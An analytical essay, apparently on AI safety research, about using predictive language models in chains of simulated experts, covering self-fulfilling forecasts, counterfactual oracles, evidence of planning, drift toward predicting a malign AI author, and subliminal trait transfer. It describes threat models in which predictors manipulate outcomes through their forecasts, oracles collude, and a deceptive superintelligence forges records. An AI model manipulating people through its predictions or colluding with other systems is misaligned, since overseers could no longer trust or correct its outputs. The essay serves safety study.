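A common reply to these worries is that ordinary training never optimises through a prediction's effects. Developers fit P to existing texts, which stay the same whatever P outputs. If half of the comparable hospitals in the records switched drugs, the same two forecasts receive very different losses.

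| Forecast | Loss on old records | Loss if the forecast makes itself true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 1.52 | 0.20 |

Training uses the middle column, so it pushes P away from 95%. A model with a half-formed tendency to manipulate would sometimes act on it during training and lose accuracy, and training would then remove the tendency.

This is a strong reply to the idea that training directly rewards manipulation, but it doesn't settle what P will do once people start acting on its forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the records contain no case in which P's prediction affected the outcome, and no case in which it could have but didn't. Training therefore doesn't favor either accounting for its influence or ignoring it. However, the records contain many people who reason about the effects of their own forecasts, such as central bankers and pollsters, and P has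 learned to predict them. Whether training could produce a system that predicts accurately only until it has a chance to manipulate is a question about agency more than about the training objective.

The reply also holds only while the records predate the predictions. If the hospital announces 95%, the switch goes ahead, and developers later train P on the outcome, the new record will seem to confirm the forecast. Retraining P on the chain's own answers can create fixed points in a similar way.

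### Forecasts for a world that never hears them

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Normally the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people see the answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" takes place. The answer goes only to an automatic scorer, which waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

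R = I_E × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, and S is a scoring rule whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. Since the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer, its best answer is the expected value of F in that situation.

They tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was made public, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6 would earn 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and its only self-confirming forecast was 10.5. The network learned only from erasures, and its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero while its public forecasts stayed wrong, as the design intends.

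Whether such an error matters depends on the question. A hospital planning its drug purchases wants to know what will happen after everyone has heard the forecast. When the forecast is a warning, the hospital wants to use it to prevent the predicted outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-negating prophecies, such as a forecast of bleeding that leads doctors to prevent it.

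The design is awkward to use. The scorer can judge whether a treatment works only if somebody gives the treatment without having seen the answer. After an erasure, people must also not ask a second oracle the same question, or the first may base its answer on a world in which they read the second's. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would resist asking. They also describe two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own influence but accounts for the other's, so together they can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast.

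A chain routinely repeats questions. Three reviewers read the same transcript, and the original question appears again at every level. An erasure would have to hide all of these answers at once and happen often enough to train P.

Developers could try to get the same effect through the condition. Hubinger and colleagues imagine people who commit to ignoring the predictor whenever a random number generator produces a particular number, and then conditioning on that number having come up. But P might infer that a hostile AI had tampered with the generator, and the predicted people might take such a convenient number as a sign that they were in a simulation. Other predictors might also exist in that world and forecast what P would have said. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think it safer to condition on a world with no powerful AI, but the hospital's letterhead can't establish that no such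 AI exists.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which has to pick its answer from a short list that people already consider safe. But answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. In their example, any five-bit message is safe, but someone needs ten bits. Splitting the message between two oracles could let them collude, unless someone can score the first oracle's half before running the second. The same objection applies to a chain that combines thousands of replies, even if each reply is harmless.

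### Predicting the past, and ignoring consequences

A prediction about the past can't cause what it predicts. The program could set every call in 2019, for example, and have P predict how a pharmacist of that year would have assessed a drug. Hubinger and colleagues see two ways to ask about the past. Developers could ask only about the period between P's last training data and its completion, for which P has no records of what happened, but that period may be too short to be useful. They could instead ask about an earlier past in which things went differently, which gives them far more freedom but requires P to set aside records that contradict the condition.

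Neither way removes all of P's influence. P may assume that any past it predicts must lead to its own existence, and it may reason acausally about similar models in that past. The hospital also has a simpler problem, because it wants advice about a new drug. A pharmacist in 2019 would have had no trial results for the drug, and a condition that supplied them would be implausible.

The most direct remedy would be a predictor that ignores the effects of its own predictions, a property Rubi and Johannes call consequence-blindness. Such a predictor treats the rest of the world as given, so only one answer is correct and there are no fixed points to choose between. One version replaces the predictor's own forecast, wherever it appears in the predicted world, with a simple system's forecast. If the simple system always announces 50% and φ(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the predictor would answer 55%. That answer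 is slightly inaccurate once announced, but the predictor hasn't selected it for its influence.

Nobody knows how to train for this property, and Rubi and Johannes think it unlikely to arise by default. A prediction can affect the outcome through the people who read it, through other AI systems that anticipate it, or by changing what people ask next, and Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the ways this can happen. For an ordinary call in the chain, P only has to predict the pharmacist's reply without regard to what the program will do with it, which is close to what P was scored on in training.

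Another approach leaves the predictor's influence in place and changes the incentive. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has several predictors compete for a fixed total score, so making the world more predictable helps the other predictors as much as the one that does it. In a chain, the competing predictors would need separate training, because several calls to one P could all gain from the same distortion.

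### Evidence that language models plan ahead

Experiments can show whether language models prepare for text they have not yet written. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explained why scoring each token separately doesn't prevent such preparation. A language model stores intermediate results at each token and can use them again at later tokens, so training on a later token's loss also adjusts the calculations at earlier ones. The model may learn to compute something that is useless for the current prediction because it will help with later ones, which they call pre-caching. Or the results that help most with the current prediction may also happen to help with later ones, which they call breadcrumbs.

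To separate the two, they trained some models while blocking the influence of later tokens on earlier calculations. On an artificial task that rewarded advance preparation, the ordinary model prepared even when each stored result had only about a 10% chance of being needed. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the blocked model. On ordinary text, blocking raised the loss of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, only from 3.28 to 3.40. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of what GPT-2 carried forward was breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

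Anthropic's researchers reported clearer planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in a 2025 study on their site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers injected a different planned word into 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

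Later studies suggest that such planning depends on the model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a representation as a plan only if it causes a later word and shapes the text before it, as when a planned "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, planning increased with size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could identify the coming rhyme from information inside the models at the line break in three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information to produce the rhyme, while the others relied on the earlier rhyme word throughout. Such information is therefore weak evidence of a plan unless changing it is shown to change the output. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some planning even in the smallest models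 it tested, and more after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

None of this shows that a model manipulates anything. Poets choose their rhymes in advance, so a good predictor of poetry should sometimes do the same, and a myopic predictor can. The text is also fixed during pre-training, so the next input token comes from the document whatever the model predicts. Pre-training therefore rewards a model for preparing internally for later tokens, but not for choosing outputs that make those tokens easier to predict. Reinforcement learning that scores a whole reply does reward early words for what they lead to, so there is less reason to assume myopia in a chain built from a model trained this way.

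The experiments show that a system trained to predict one token at a time can look further ahead, which rules out one argument for safety. They provide little evidence about planning across separate calls, where P keeps no internal results and can influence later calls only through the text. Developers could test for such planning by collecting real pharmacists' replies to questions like the hospital's. If P's pharmacists refer the physician to the handbook much more often than the real ones do, and more often still when P's replies feed into later calls, P may be selecting replies for their effect on those calls.

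## Whether later steps still predict a human

Each reply the program adds to a condition is also evidence about who is writing, which P has to infer before it can predict the next line. If the replies came faster than people work, or are better than people usually manage, an AI may be a more likely author than a pharmacist. After enough steps, P may predict what a machine would write, even if the program specifies a human author at every step.

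### How a good answer changes the likely author

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 such a game most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a program. Other kinds of work also become more likely to come from an AI as AI systems improve and write more of the web. They saw a small case of this in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. After the model had written a short essay on the future of AI, it completed the words "This article was written by" with "an AI writer". When the same words came before the essay, it gave the name Sophia. OpenAI had tuned this model to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

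If P predicted an ordinary chat assistant, the text would be fairly harmless, though the chain would no longer consist of predicted humans. Hubinger and colleagues fear that P would instead predict a powerful AI with hostile aims and reproduce its manipulative text as well as it could. P wouldn't need to be powerful itself or to have seen any such text. They compare P to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human.

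This is their reason for rejecting most factored designs, which split a problem among many calls. Suppose P predicts a year of research by a human team, and the program then presents that research to P as already existing today and has P predict the next year's. A year's work is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so the second prompt describes a less likely situation than the first, and a third would describe an even less likely one. A powerful AI could fake any record, so the probability that one already existed and faked the whole record stays roughly constant. After enough steps, forgery becomes the better explanation for the record.

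### Five answers in one condition

The following numbers are invented, as an illustration. Suppose the odds of an AI author start at one in a million, and each fed-back answer is 20 times likelier if an AI is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds after n answers are

0.000001 × 20ⁿ.

| Fed-back answers | Odds of an AI author | Chance of an AI author |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
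| 4 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 6 | 64 | 98% |

A developer who tested the chain with up to three answers would almost never see an AI author, but would usually see one with five answers.

According to Hubinger and colleagues, a condition becomes unsafe once P assigns it a lower probability than the existence of a malign AI that could have faked it. If people write such an answer one time in twenty, five such answers together have a probability of one in 3.2 million, which is below the starting figure of one in a million. Developers can cross the limit without noticing because it depends on P's probabilities rather than their own.

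The limit assumes that the AI would know what to fake. That is plausible for a famous research project, but less so for one hospital's notes on blood thinners. If only one such AI in a thousand would try, the starting odds fall to one in a billion. This adds less safety than one might expect, because seven answers then raise the odds to 1.28.

Parallel runs avoid the compounding. Suppose the program makes 1,000 independent runs, each conditioned on one such answer and without access to the others. Each run has a 0.00002 chance of predicting an AI, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00002)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. This is why Hubinger and colleagues allow parallel runs but rule out serial ones. They add that if each run independently has a probability p of predicting a deceptive AI, developers should expect to encounter one after about 1/p runs, which is 50,000 here.

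The drawback is that no run can build on another. The hospital could still have P predict the statistician, the pharmacist and the accountant separately, and let its real physician combine the replies, so that none of P's output goes back into P. But a real physician can read only a limited number of replies, so the hospital would have to give up the large tree.

### Whether ordinary answers are surprising

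The illustration depends on the factor of 20, but for an ordinary reply the factor should be close to 1. If P samples a reply from its own prediction of what a pharmacist would write, the reply is typical of pharmacists as P models them. Individual samples will look slightly more or less like an AI's work, but the odds stay the same on average as long as P updates consistently and the condition correctly describes where the reply came from. Odds of one in a million would then reach 3.2 in at most one chain in 3.2 million.

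Ordinary text generation already feeds a language model's output back to it, one word at a time. Hubinger and colleagues expect that any competitive use of predictors will need step-by-step reasoning, and they consider such reasoning compatible with conditions that specify a human reasoner. This is in tension with their rejection of factored designs, but the two views are consistent if the danger comes from how the program chooses and presents replies, and not from feeding them back.

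In a real chain, the condition used to predict one person can easily leave out how another person's reply was produced. The statistician's reply may come from a call that included the full trial results and the work of many helpers, while the condition used to predict the physician shows only that a colleague answered within the hour. The reply is surprisingly good for that setting, even though it was typical of the call that produced it.

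Selecting the best drafts also makes replies look more like the work of a capable AI. If the program samples twenty drafts and keeps the best, a person would write that well about one time in twenty, while a capable AI might do so every time. The selected draft therefore multiplies the odds of an AI author by about 20. The reviewers and filters that make the chain more reliable also select, so better quality control makes the replies look less like the work of unaided people. A filter that passes only the better half of drafts can double the odds of an AI author with each reply, and twenty such replies in one file can raise them from one in a million to about even.

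P keeps no memory between calls, so only the replies in the current condition affect its prediction. In a tree with three subquestions per node, each condition contains three replies, which gives a 0.8% chance of an AI author in the illustration. But replies near the top summarise far more work. In the tree of 88,573 people, each of the three replies to the top node draws on the work of 29,524 calls, or about fifteen years of full-time work at an hour per call. If the reply is visibly better than one colleague could write, it may be much more than 20 times likelier to come from an AI. And if any call does predict an AI, its reply makes an AI author more likely in the call above it.

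Hubinger and colleagues discuss asking for less as one remedy. Developers could list conditions from most to least probable, measure how much the answers improve down the list, and stop when they no longer improve, because going further adds risk without adding ability. This is probably enough for a hospital that wants competent routine advice. It suits a large tree less well, because people would build one to get answers that nobody could otherwise write.

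### Evidence that counts for less each time

The illustration also assumes that every answer counts in full as evidence about the author. Replies from the same P share a style and some mistakes, so the tenth should be weaker evidence than the first. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, with later examples adding less evidence than earlier ones. The researchers gave the model up to 128 sample answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath's, and measured how readily it then answered in character. A formula that multiplied prior odds by evidence accumulating at this slowing rate predicted the model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data.

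*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which a model changes its mind after

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1 − α))

observations. Here b is the logarithm of the starting odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly further observations lose value. In the illustration b is −13.8 and γ is 3.0. With no loss of value (α = 0), the odds become even after 4.6 answers, and with α = 0.5 they become even after about 21. The change is still abrupt. With α = 0.5 the chance of an AI author is 1.3% after ten answers and 99% after forty, so a successful test with ten says little about a chain that uses forty.

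Real models also don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked small open models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them what share of the texts came from AI. Under Bayes' rule, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should increase the log odds of AI authorship by 2.77. The shift was smaller than that in models with only pre-training, and larger in most versions with further training. If the same holds for larger models and for evidence inside the text, a chain built from a model with only pre-training would take longer than Bayes' rule implies to drift towards predicting an AI author.

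### Describing a real team

A good condition can make fast or excellent replies plausible as human work. An ordinary hospital committee is enough to explain the five or seventeen calls about the blood thinner, if the memos carry plausible dates. The tree of 88,573 people would take 100 pharmacists about five months at an hour per node, which is too much for a hospital but perhaps not for a national drug regulator.

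Such a description has two drawbacks. Its later dates place the predicted people further in the future, where Hubinger and colleagues expect a less surprising condition to be enough to make P predict a deceptive AI. The replies must also look like the work of a hundred people, although they all come from one model. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding evidence that developers build AI by some relatively safe method, so that if P predicts an AI author anyway, it is more likely to predict a benign one.

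Dates in a text have little effect on whether recent models attribute it to a human or an AI, even though an early date could rule out an AI author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. For each of the three leading models they tested, this changed at most four verdicts on who wrote the prose and at most four on who supplied the ideas. But dates do sometimes mislead models. When Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a text predated language models, its accuracy in identifying who wrote the prose of AI-written texts with human ideas fell from 80% to 35%.

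Naming a well-known expert in the condition is risky for a related reason. Opus 5.5 identified the writers of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, but of none of 91 stories by unknown authors. A model with that ability may detect that a famous pharmacist didn't write a reply attributed to her. With an obscure pharmacist, it would have much less of her writing to compare with the reply.

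### Recognising AI text, and the model's own

Last year, a developer could still hope that P would not notice AI text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most of ten models failed to recognise their own writing, and that their guesses about which model had written a text were close to chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed. In a pilot for Laubrock's study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote short German chat messages and then judged them. Across all versions of the question, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

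Newer results from Desai and colleagues supersede those. In their tests, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged about one human text in 10,000. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The share of documents for which a model correctly judged the origin of both the prose and the ideas rose from 27% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 91% for Claude Fable 5.2, closely tracking general ability. Their documents averaged 751 words, whereas Laubrock's messages had at most 25, and a pharmacist's memo is closer in length to Desai's documents. Rewriting P's replies in a human style might not help either. When people wrote up an AI's ideas in their own words, Fable 5.2 still attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time, though other leading models did so only 30% to 80% of the time.

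Hubinger and colleagues doubted that developers could hide the origin of text fed back into a model, because many things are easier to check than to produce. For example, P might output a made-up trial registration number in one call and, in the next, have enough information to detect that no such trial exists.

Developers could instead remove AI text from the training data, hoping that P learns never to predict it. But any AI text they miss would train P to predict AI text, and a detector that catches 97% of AI-written pages would miss 30,000 in every million. A powerful AI could also persuade people to write what it wanted.

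### Knowing the source and predicting a person anyway

In all these tests, a model has to identify who wrote a text, whereas P only continues it. A model may contain information about who wrote a text without using it. In six pre-trained models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, Laubrock's probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how widely a model spreads its next-token predictions, to test whether it recognises its own text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was more certain when reading its own replies than when reading other models' replies to the same questions, but the purely pre-trained version was not. In a series of OLMo-3 32B checkpoints, the difference was absent after pre-training and appeared with the first stage of fine-tuning. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment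 in which a chat model recognised its own text but its pre-trained version did poorly.

This further supports building the chain from a purely pre-trained model. But it doesn't prove that such a model keeps predicting people, because two authors can be equally hard to predict and still write different things. G. and Lindsey also tested fairly old models, and the effect grew with size among the fine-tuned ones.

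Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways P could generalise if it identifies text as its own. It might predict what would follow if that text existed on the internet, whatever its source. Or it might predict whatever it would itself say next, in which case any output would be accurate and developers could guarantee nothing about it. Training on ordinary text doesn't determine which P will do. Hubinger and colleagues think the first behaviour is plausible, and they expect AI companies to work on the problem anyway because a model that predicts only itself isn't useful.

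Experiments with personas suggest that a model can recognise its own text and still stay in a role. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries in 22 roles and then asked it, in each role, whether it had written them. In its default role, it claimed 85–88% of its ordinary summaries and almost no human ones. It claimed 89% of the summaries it had written as a librarian but only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. When told to be the pirate, it claimed the pirate's summaries more readily than it did in any other role. Which summaries the model claimed therefore depended on its role. But developers had trained this model to follow instructions, and playing a pirate on request is very different from accurately predicting a particular pharmacist.

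### Why a trained policy is in a different position

Under IDA, X learns to give the assisted overseer's answer, so it doesn't have to infer who is writing. The overseer normally uses excellent replies from earlier versions of X to produce that answer. Even for H′, the model of the overseer in the 2018 experiments, a run of strong replies is no evidence of another author, because H′ learned from transcripts in which the real overseer always wrote the next line after X's replies.

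Developers of a chain could imitate this by having real pharmacists work with P's replies, recording what the pharmacists write, and fine-tuning P on only those lines. P's training data would then include direct evidence that a person comes next, at least in chains no longer than the recorded ones.

IDA isn't completely immune, because developers today would almost certainly start X from a pre-trained language model. Hubinger and colleagues think that fine-tuned model may either stop being a predictor or remain one with a condition built in. If it does remain a predictor, the training answers fit both "an overseer with help wrote this" and "an AI imitating an overseer wrote this". Training can't distinguish the two descriptions until they lead to different answers.

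### Retraining the predictor on the chain's answers

A mixed design would run the chain, train P on the resulting questions and answers, and run the chain again with the new P. This resembles imitative amplification, except that predicted people replace the overseer. The design is attractive because the retrained P might answer in one call a question that previously took seventeen, so the program would have fewer replies to feed back.

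Hubinger and colleagues name two dangers in training a predictor on the results of amplification. The predictor becomes more likely to predict AI authors, because its training data includes AI text. It also becomes more likely to predict itself, which allows self-fulfilling predictions and several self-consistent outcomes.

They also reply that if P realises what is going on and tries to predict the final result of the whole procedure, this should be no worse than carrying out the procedure, because the developers were going to get that result anyway. If amplification is safe, P has only reached a safe result with less training.

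The reply holds only if P predicts that result and nothing else. P might instead predict a malign superintelligence that is pretending to take part in the amplification. One such model could corrupt every later round, because any model that predicts the procedure's outcome must then include the superintelligence's contribution.

The shortcut may also change the procedure's outcome. If early models guess that outcome and later models learn from their guesses, the guesses can become self-fulfilling.

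### Shrinking questions and circular ones

Whether early guesses matter depends on how people split the questions. Suppose the predicted accountant works out the new drug's cost over several months by asking for its cost over one month fewer and adding €10,000. For zero months, she answers €0 without help. The first P wrongly predicts €100,000 for every question. The table shows the answers, in thousands of euros, as each new P learns from the round before.

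| Round | 0 months | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 130 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The question that can be answered without subquestions is answered correctly first, followed by the questions that depend on it, and after four rounds none of the answers depend on the first guess. Every subquestion is strictly smaller than the question it came from, so only one set of answers is consistent.

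Now suppose the physician decides whether the drug is safe by asking whether comparable hospitals consider it safe, and their predicted physicians decide by asking whether it is safe. Each answer copies the other, so two "yes" answers are consistent, and so are two "no" answers. Retraining preserves whichever of these pairs the first P predicted. If the first P predicted one "yes" and one "no", the answers swap in every round. Outside evidence can remove the ambiguity. For example, if each hospital gave half the weight to its own patient records when estimating the risk, only one pair of estimates would be consistent.

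Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, in theory, imitative amplification has a single fixed point if every subquestion is a strict reduction. In practice, the tree has a finite depth and people don't always reduce questions strictly, so there may be several fixed points, and the early predictors determine which one the procedure reaches. If those predictors favoured predictable worlds, the result could be very unsafe.

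Retraining can bring back the circularity that a depth limit seems to prevent by letting a person at level three consult only level two. Once P has learned the whole tree's answers, a call at the bottom level no longer predicts what an unaided person would say. It may return the top-level answer from the previous round, so a physician who asks about other hospitals may get her own earlier opinion back.

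### What else the answers might carry

Retraining might also pass on traits that no reader can see in the answers. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect and tests it further. Experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes says cats when asked for its favourite animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students trained on such sequences often pick up the teacher's trait or a related one.

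At the hospital, the next P could therefore acquire an unwanted tendency even if reviewers approved every answer in the training set. However, Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in the open models they tested. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

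The effect also depended on context. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 97.9% of answers when the opening instruction was the same as in training, and in 13.0% with no opening instruction. This dependence on context is less reassuring for a chain than for most uses of a model, because the hospital would probably use the same letterhead and format for its training examples and its later questions. Developers can reduce the risk by training all of P's weights. They can also train a second copy on real pharmacists' answers to the same questions, and investigate any difference between the two models that their training answers don't explain.

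### Whether retraining restores IDA's arguments

Retraining restores the succession of models that the basin argument needs, but it doesn't provide an agent that wants its successor to be better. The training procedure only copies the chain's answers, along with any tendency to play down rare interactions. The chain also wouldn't necessarily become better informed. If the trial results P predicts imply a 30% risk but the pharmacists it predicts say 2%, retraining teaches the new P to give the 2% figure more directly.

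Shorter chains are more reliable in one respect, since they have fewer places to fail, but any mistake that passes the checks becomes part of the weights. The case for myopia also gets weaker, because P now trains on records that its own earlier outputs helped create.

Developers could fix much of this by having a real physician read the replies and write the answers that the next P learns from. Her judgement would then enter every round, and P could learn from her corrections as well as its own text. But that is IDA with a language model as X, and its safety would again depend on how faithfully each new model copies her.

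## How closely predicted people match real ones

Even if P predicts a human at every step, the predicted pharmacist may be more agreeable, better informed or less willing to admit doubt than any real one. Researchers have compared language models' predictions with real people's answers for several years, mostly hoping to replace survey respondents. Their experiments cover opinions and simple choices fairly well, but rarely test the kind of work a person would do in an hour at a desk.

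### Three kinds of resemblance

A predictor can match a population, an individual, or a careful person's reasoning. It matches a population if the predicted answers have the same average and spread as the real ones, and an individual if it gives the answer that person would give. It matches careful reasoning only if the predicted person, given an unfamiliar question, looks for the same evidence and notices the same gaps as a careful real person would.

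A predictor can be accurate about a population but less accurate about the individuals in it, or the reverse. Suppose 30 of 100 pharmacists would object to a proposal. A predictor that picks 30 at random to object matches the population's objection rate, but is right about only 58% of individuals on average (0.3² + 0.7²). A predictor that predicts no objections is right about 70% of individuals, but removes every objection from the tree.

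| Argument | Resemblance it needs |
|---|---|
| Basin of corrigibility | How a person behaves when her interests differ from her employer's. The match must be individual if developers rely on a particular volunteer. |
| Ascription universality | Careful reasoning about unfamiliar questions |
| Reliability | The population's spread, so that reviewers disagree as often as real ones, and enough careful reasoning to recognise errors |
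| Myopic training | Very little, because the argument concerns how P selects its output. Population averages help developers test for slanted predictions. |

### Predicting a particular person

The best-known experiment is described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. They repeated these measures two weeks later to show how consistently people answer. A language model then predicted each person's answers from what the researchers told it about that person. The paper's original version reported that the model predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately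 as they reproduced their own two weeks later. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5.

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Economic games (average error) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Always choosing the most common survey answer would have matched 59.3% of answers, so the interviews and surveys helped a lot. They didn't help with the games, where predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28. The simulated players tended to choose whatever earned the most money, while a model fine-tuned on other participants' choices was too generous. This is a bad sign for the basin argument, which depends on what people do when their interests conflict with someone else's.

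Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had less success predicting individuals. They built "digital twins" by giving a model, usually GPT-4.1, one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared 1,784 people with their twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The twins were also poor at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, with an average correlation of only 0.20 between twins and people.

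The questions probably explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes, while many of the new studies covered subjects that the twins' data barely touched, such as hiring algorithms. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) fits this explanation. Its simulated finance chiefs tracked the real ones' survey answers best when the model had their earlier answers, and did poorly for executives answering for the first time. A pharmacist's past memos about drug purchases should therefore help P predict her next one, but may not help much with a question unlike any she has faced.

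Giving a model a short description of a person barely changes its predictions of that person's choices. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. Details such as age, education and questionnaire scores changed the models' predictions of individual choices by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

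A person's behaviour in other tasks is somewhat more useful. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data from 591 people who each completed several kinds of task. When the model predicted choices about risk and delay from behaviour in an unrelated kind of task, it typically gave the real choice a probability of about 49%, compared with 48% for an ordinary pre-trained model given the same information.

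### Predicting a population

The twins' average answers differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, and the twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues' simulated survey answers also varied too little, with 0.70 times the real spread when based on demographics alone and 0.87 times when based on interviews and surveys. Simulated answers to different questions were also too strongly correlated. The average correlation was 0.12 among people, 0.36 in the simulations based on demographics alone, and 0.21 in those based on interviews and surveys.

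Nearly all of these simulations used chat models, which may account for much of the problem. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) attributes low diversity, bias and sycophancy to the training that turns a predictor into an assistant. The Psych-201 results support this view. Binz and colleagues tested three model families and found that pre-trained models predicted people better than their assistant versions in almost every comparison. The difference was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, and it was largest for reasoning and language tasks.

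*SimBench* (2025) also reports that pre-trained models tend to do better on questions where people disagree, while instruction-tuned models do better on questions where people agree. A chain's reviewers matter most when people disagree, so this is another reason to build P from a model with only pre-training.

Sampling predicted people may also be the wrong way to learn how opinions are split. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models describe the distribution of opinions more accurately than they reproduce it through sampling. The hospital could have P predict the results table of a survey of pharmacists, then compare the share who object in that table with the share of predicted reviewers who object.

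### What these faults would do in a tree

When predicted people vary less than real ones, it is mostly rare objections that disappear. Suppose levels of concern follow a bell curve, and a reviewer objects only when her concern is at least two standard deviations above the average. The table applies the spreads from the survey simulations to this invented case.

| Spread compared with real people | One reviewer objects | At least one of 100 objects |
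|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 0.87 | 1.1% | 66% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 19% |

A majority vote would hardly change. A filter that takes a single well-argued objection seriously would lose much of its value.

Peng and colleagues' twins also had near-perfect knowledge in areas where people make mistakes. A predicted pharmacist who knows more than a real one may give better answers, but she may also stop writing "I am not sure", the phrase that prompts the program to consult a record or send the question back. Suppose 100 questions in a large tree are beyond her knowledge. If a real pharmacist would flag 80 of them and the predicted one flags 20, then 80 guesses go up the tree without a warning instead of 20. The physician above can't tell these guesses from answers the pharmacist knew.

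The twins were more likely than real people to think that others are fair and can be trusted, and they tended to give socially desirable answers. A physician with these traits might accept a colleague's claim that the safety board had settled the question of bleeding, without asking to see the ruling. She would also be less likely to tell the hospital that its plan is bad.

Stereotyping would make it harder to improve a node by choosing a better person for it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated twins' answers differed by 0.132 on average from those of simulations given only demographics, and by 0.252 from the real person's answers. Developers who supplied a sceptical pharmacist's correspondence might therefore get a typical pharmacist's answers instead of hers. The richer simulations by Park and colleagues did better, agreeing with the real person 3.6 percentage points more often than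 with a demographic prediction.

Predicted people may also react too strongly to what they read. In five published experiments, the demographic simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the richer ones by 4.9. In a tree, the wording of a subquestion could sway a predicted pharmacist far more than a real one. Persuasive ideas would then spread more easily from call to call.

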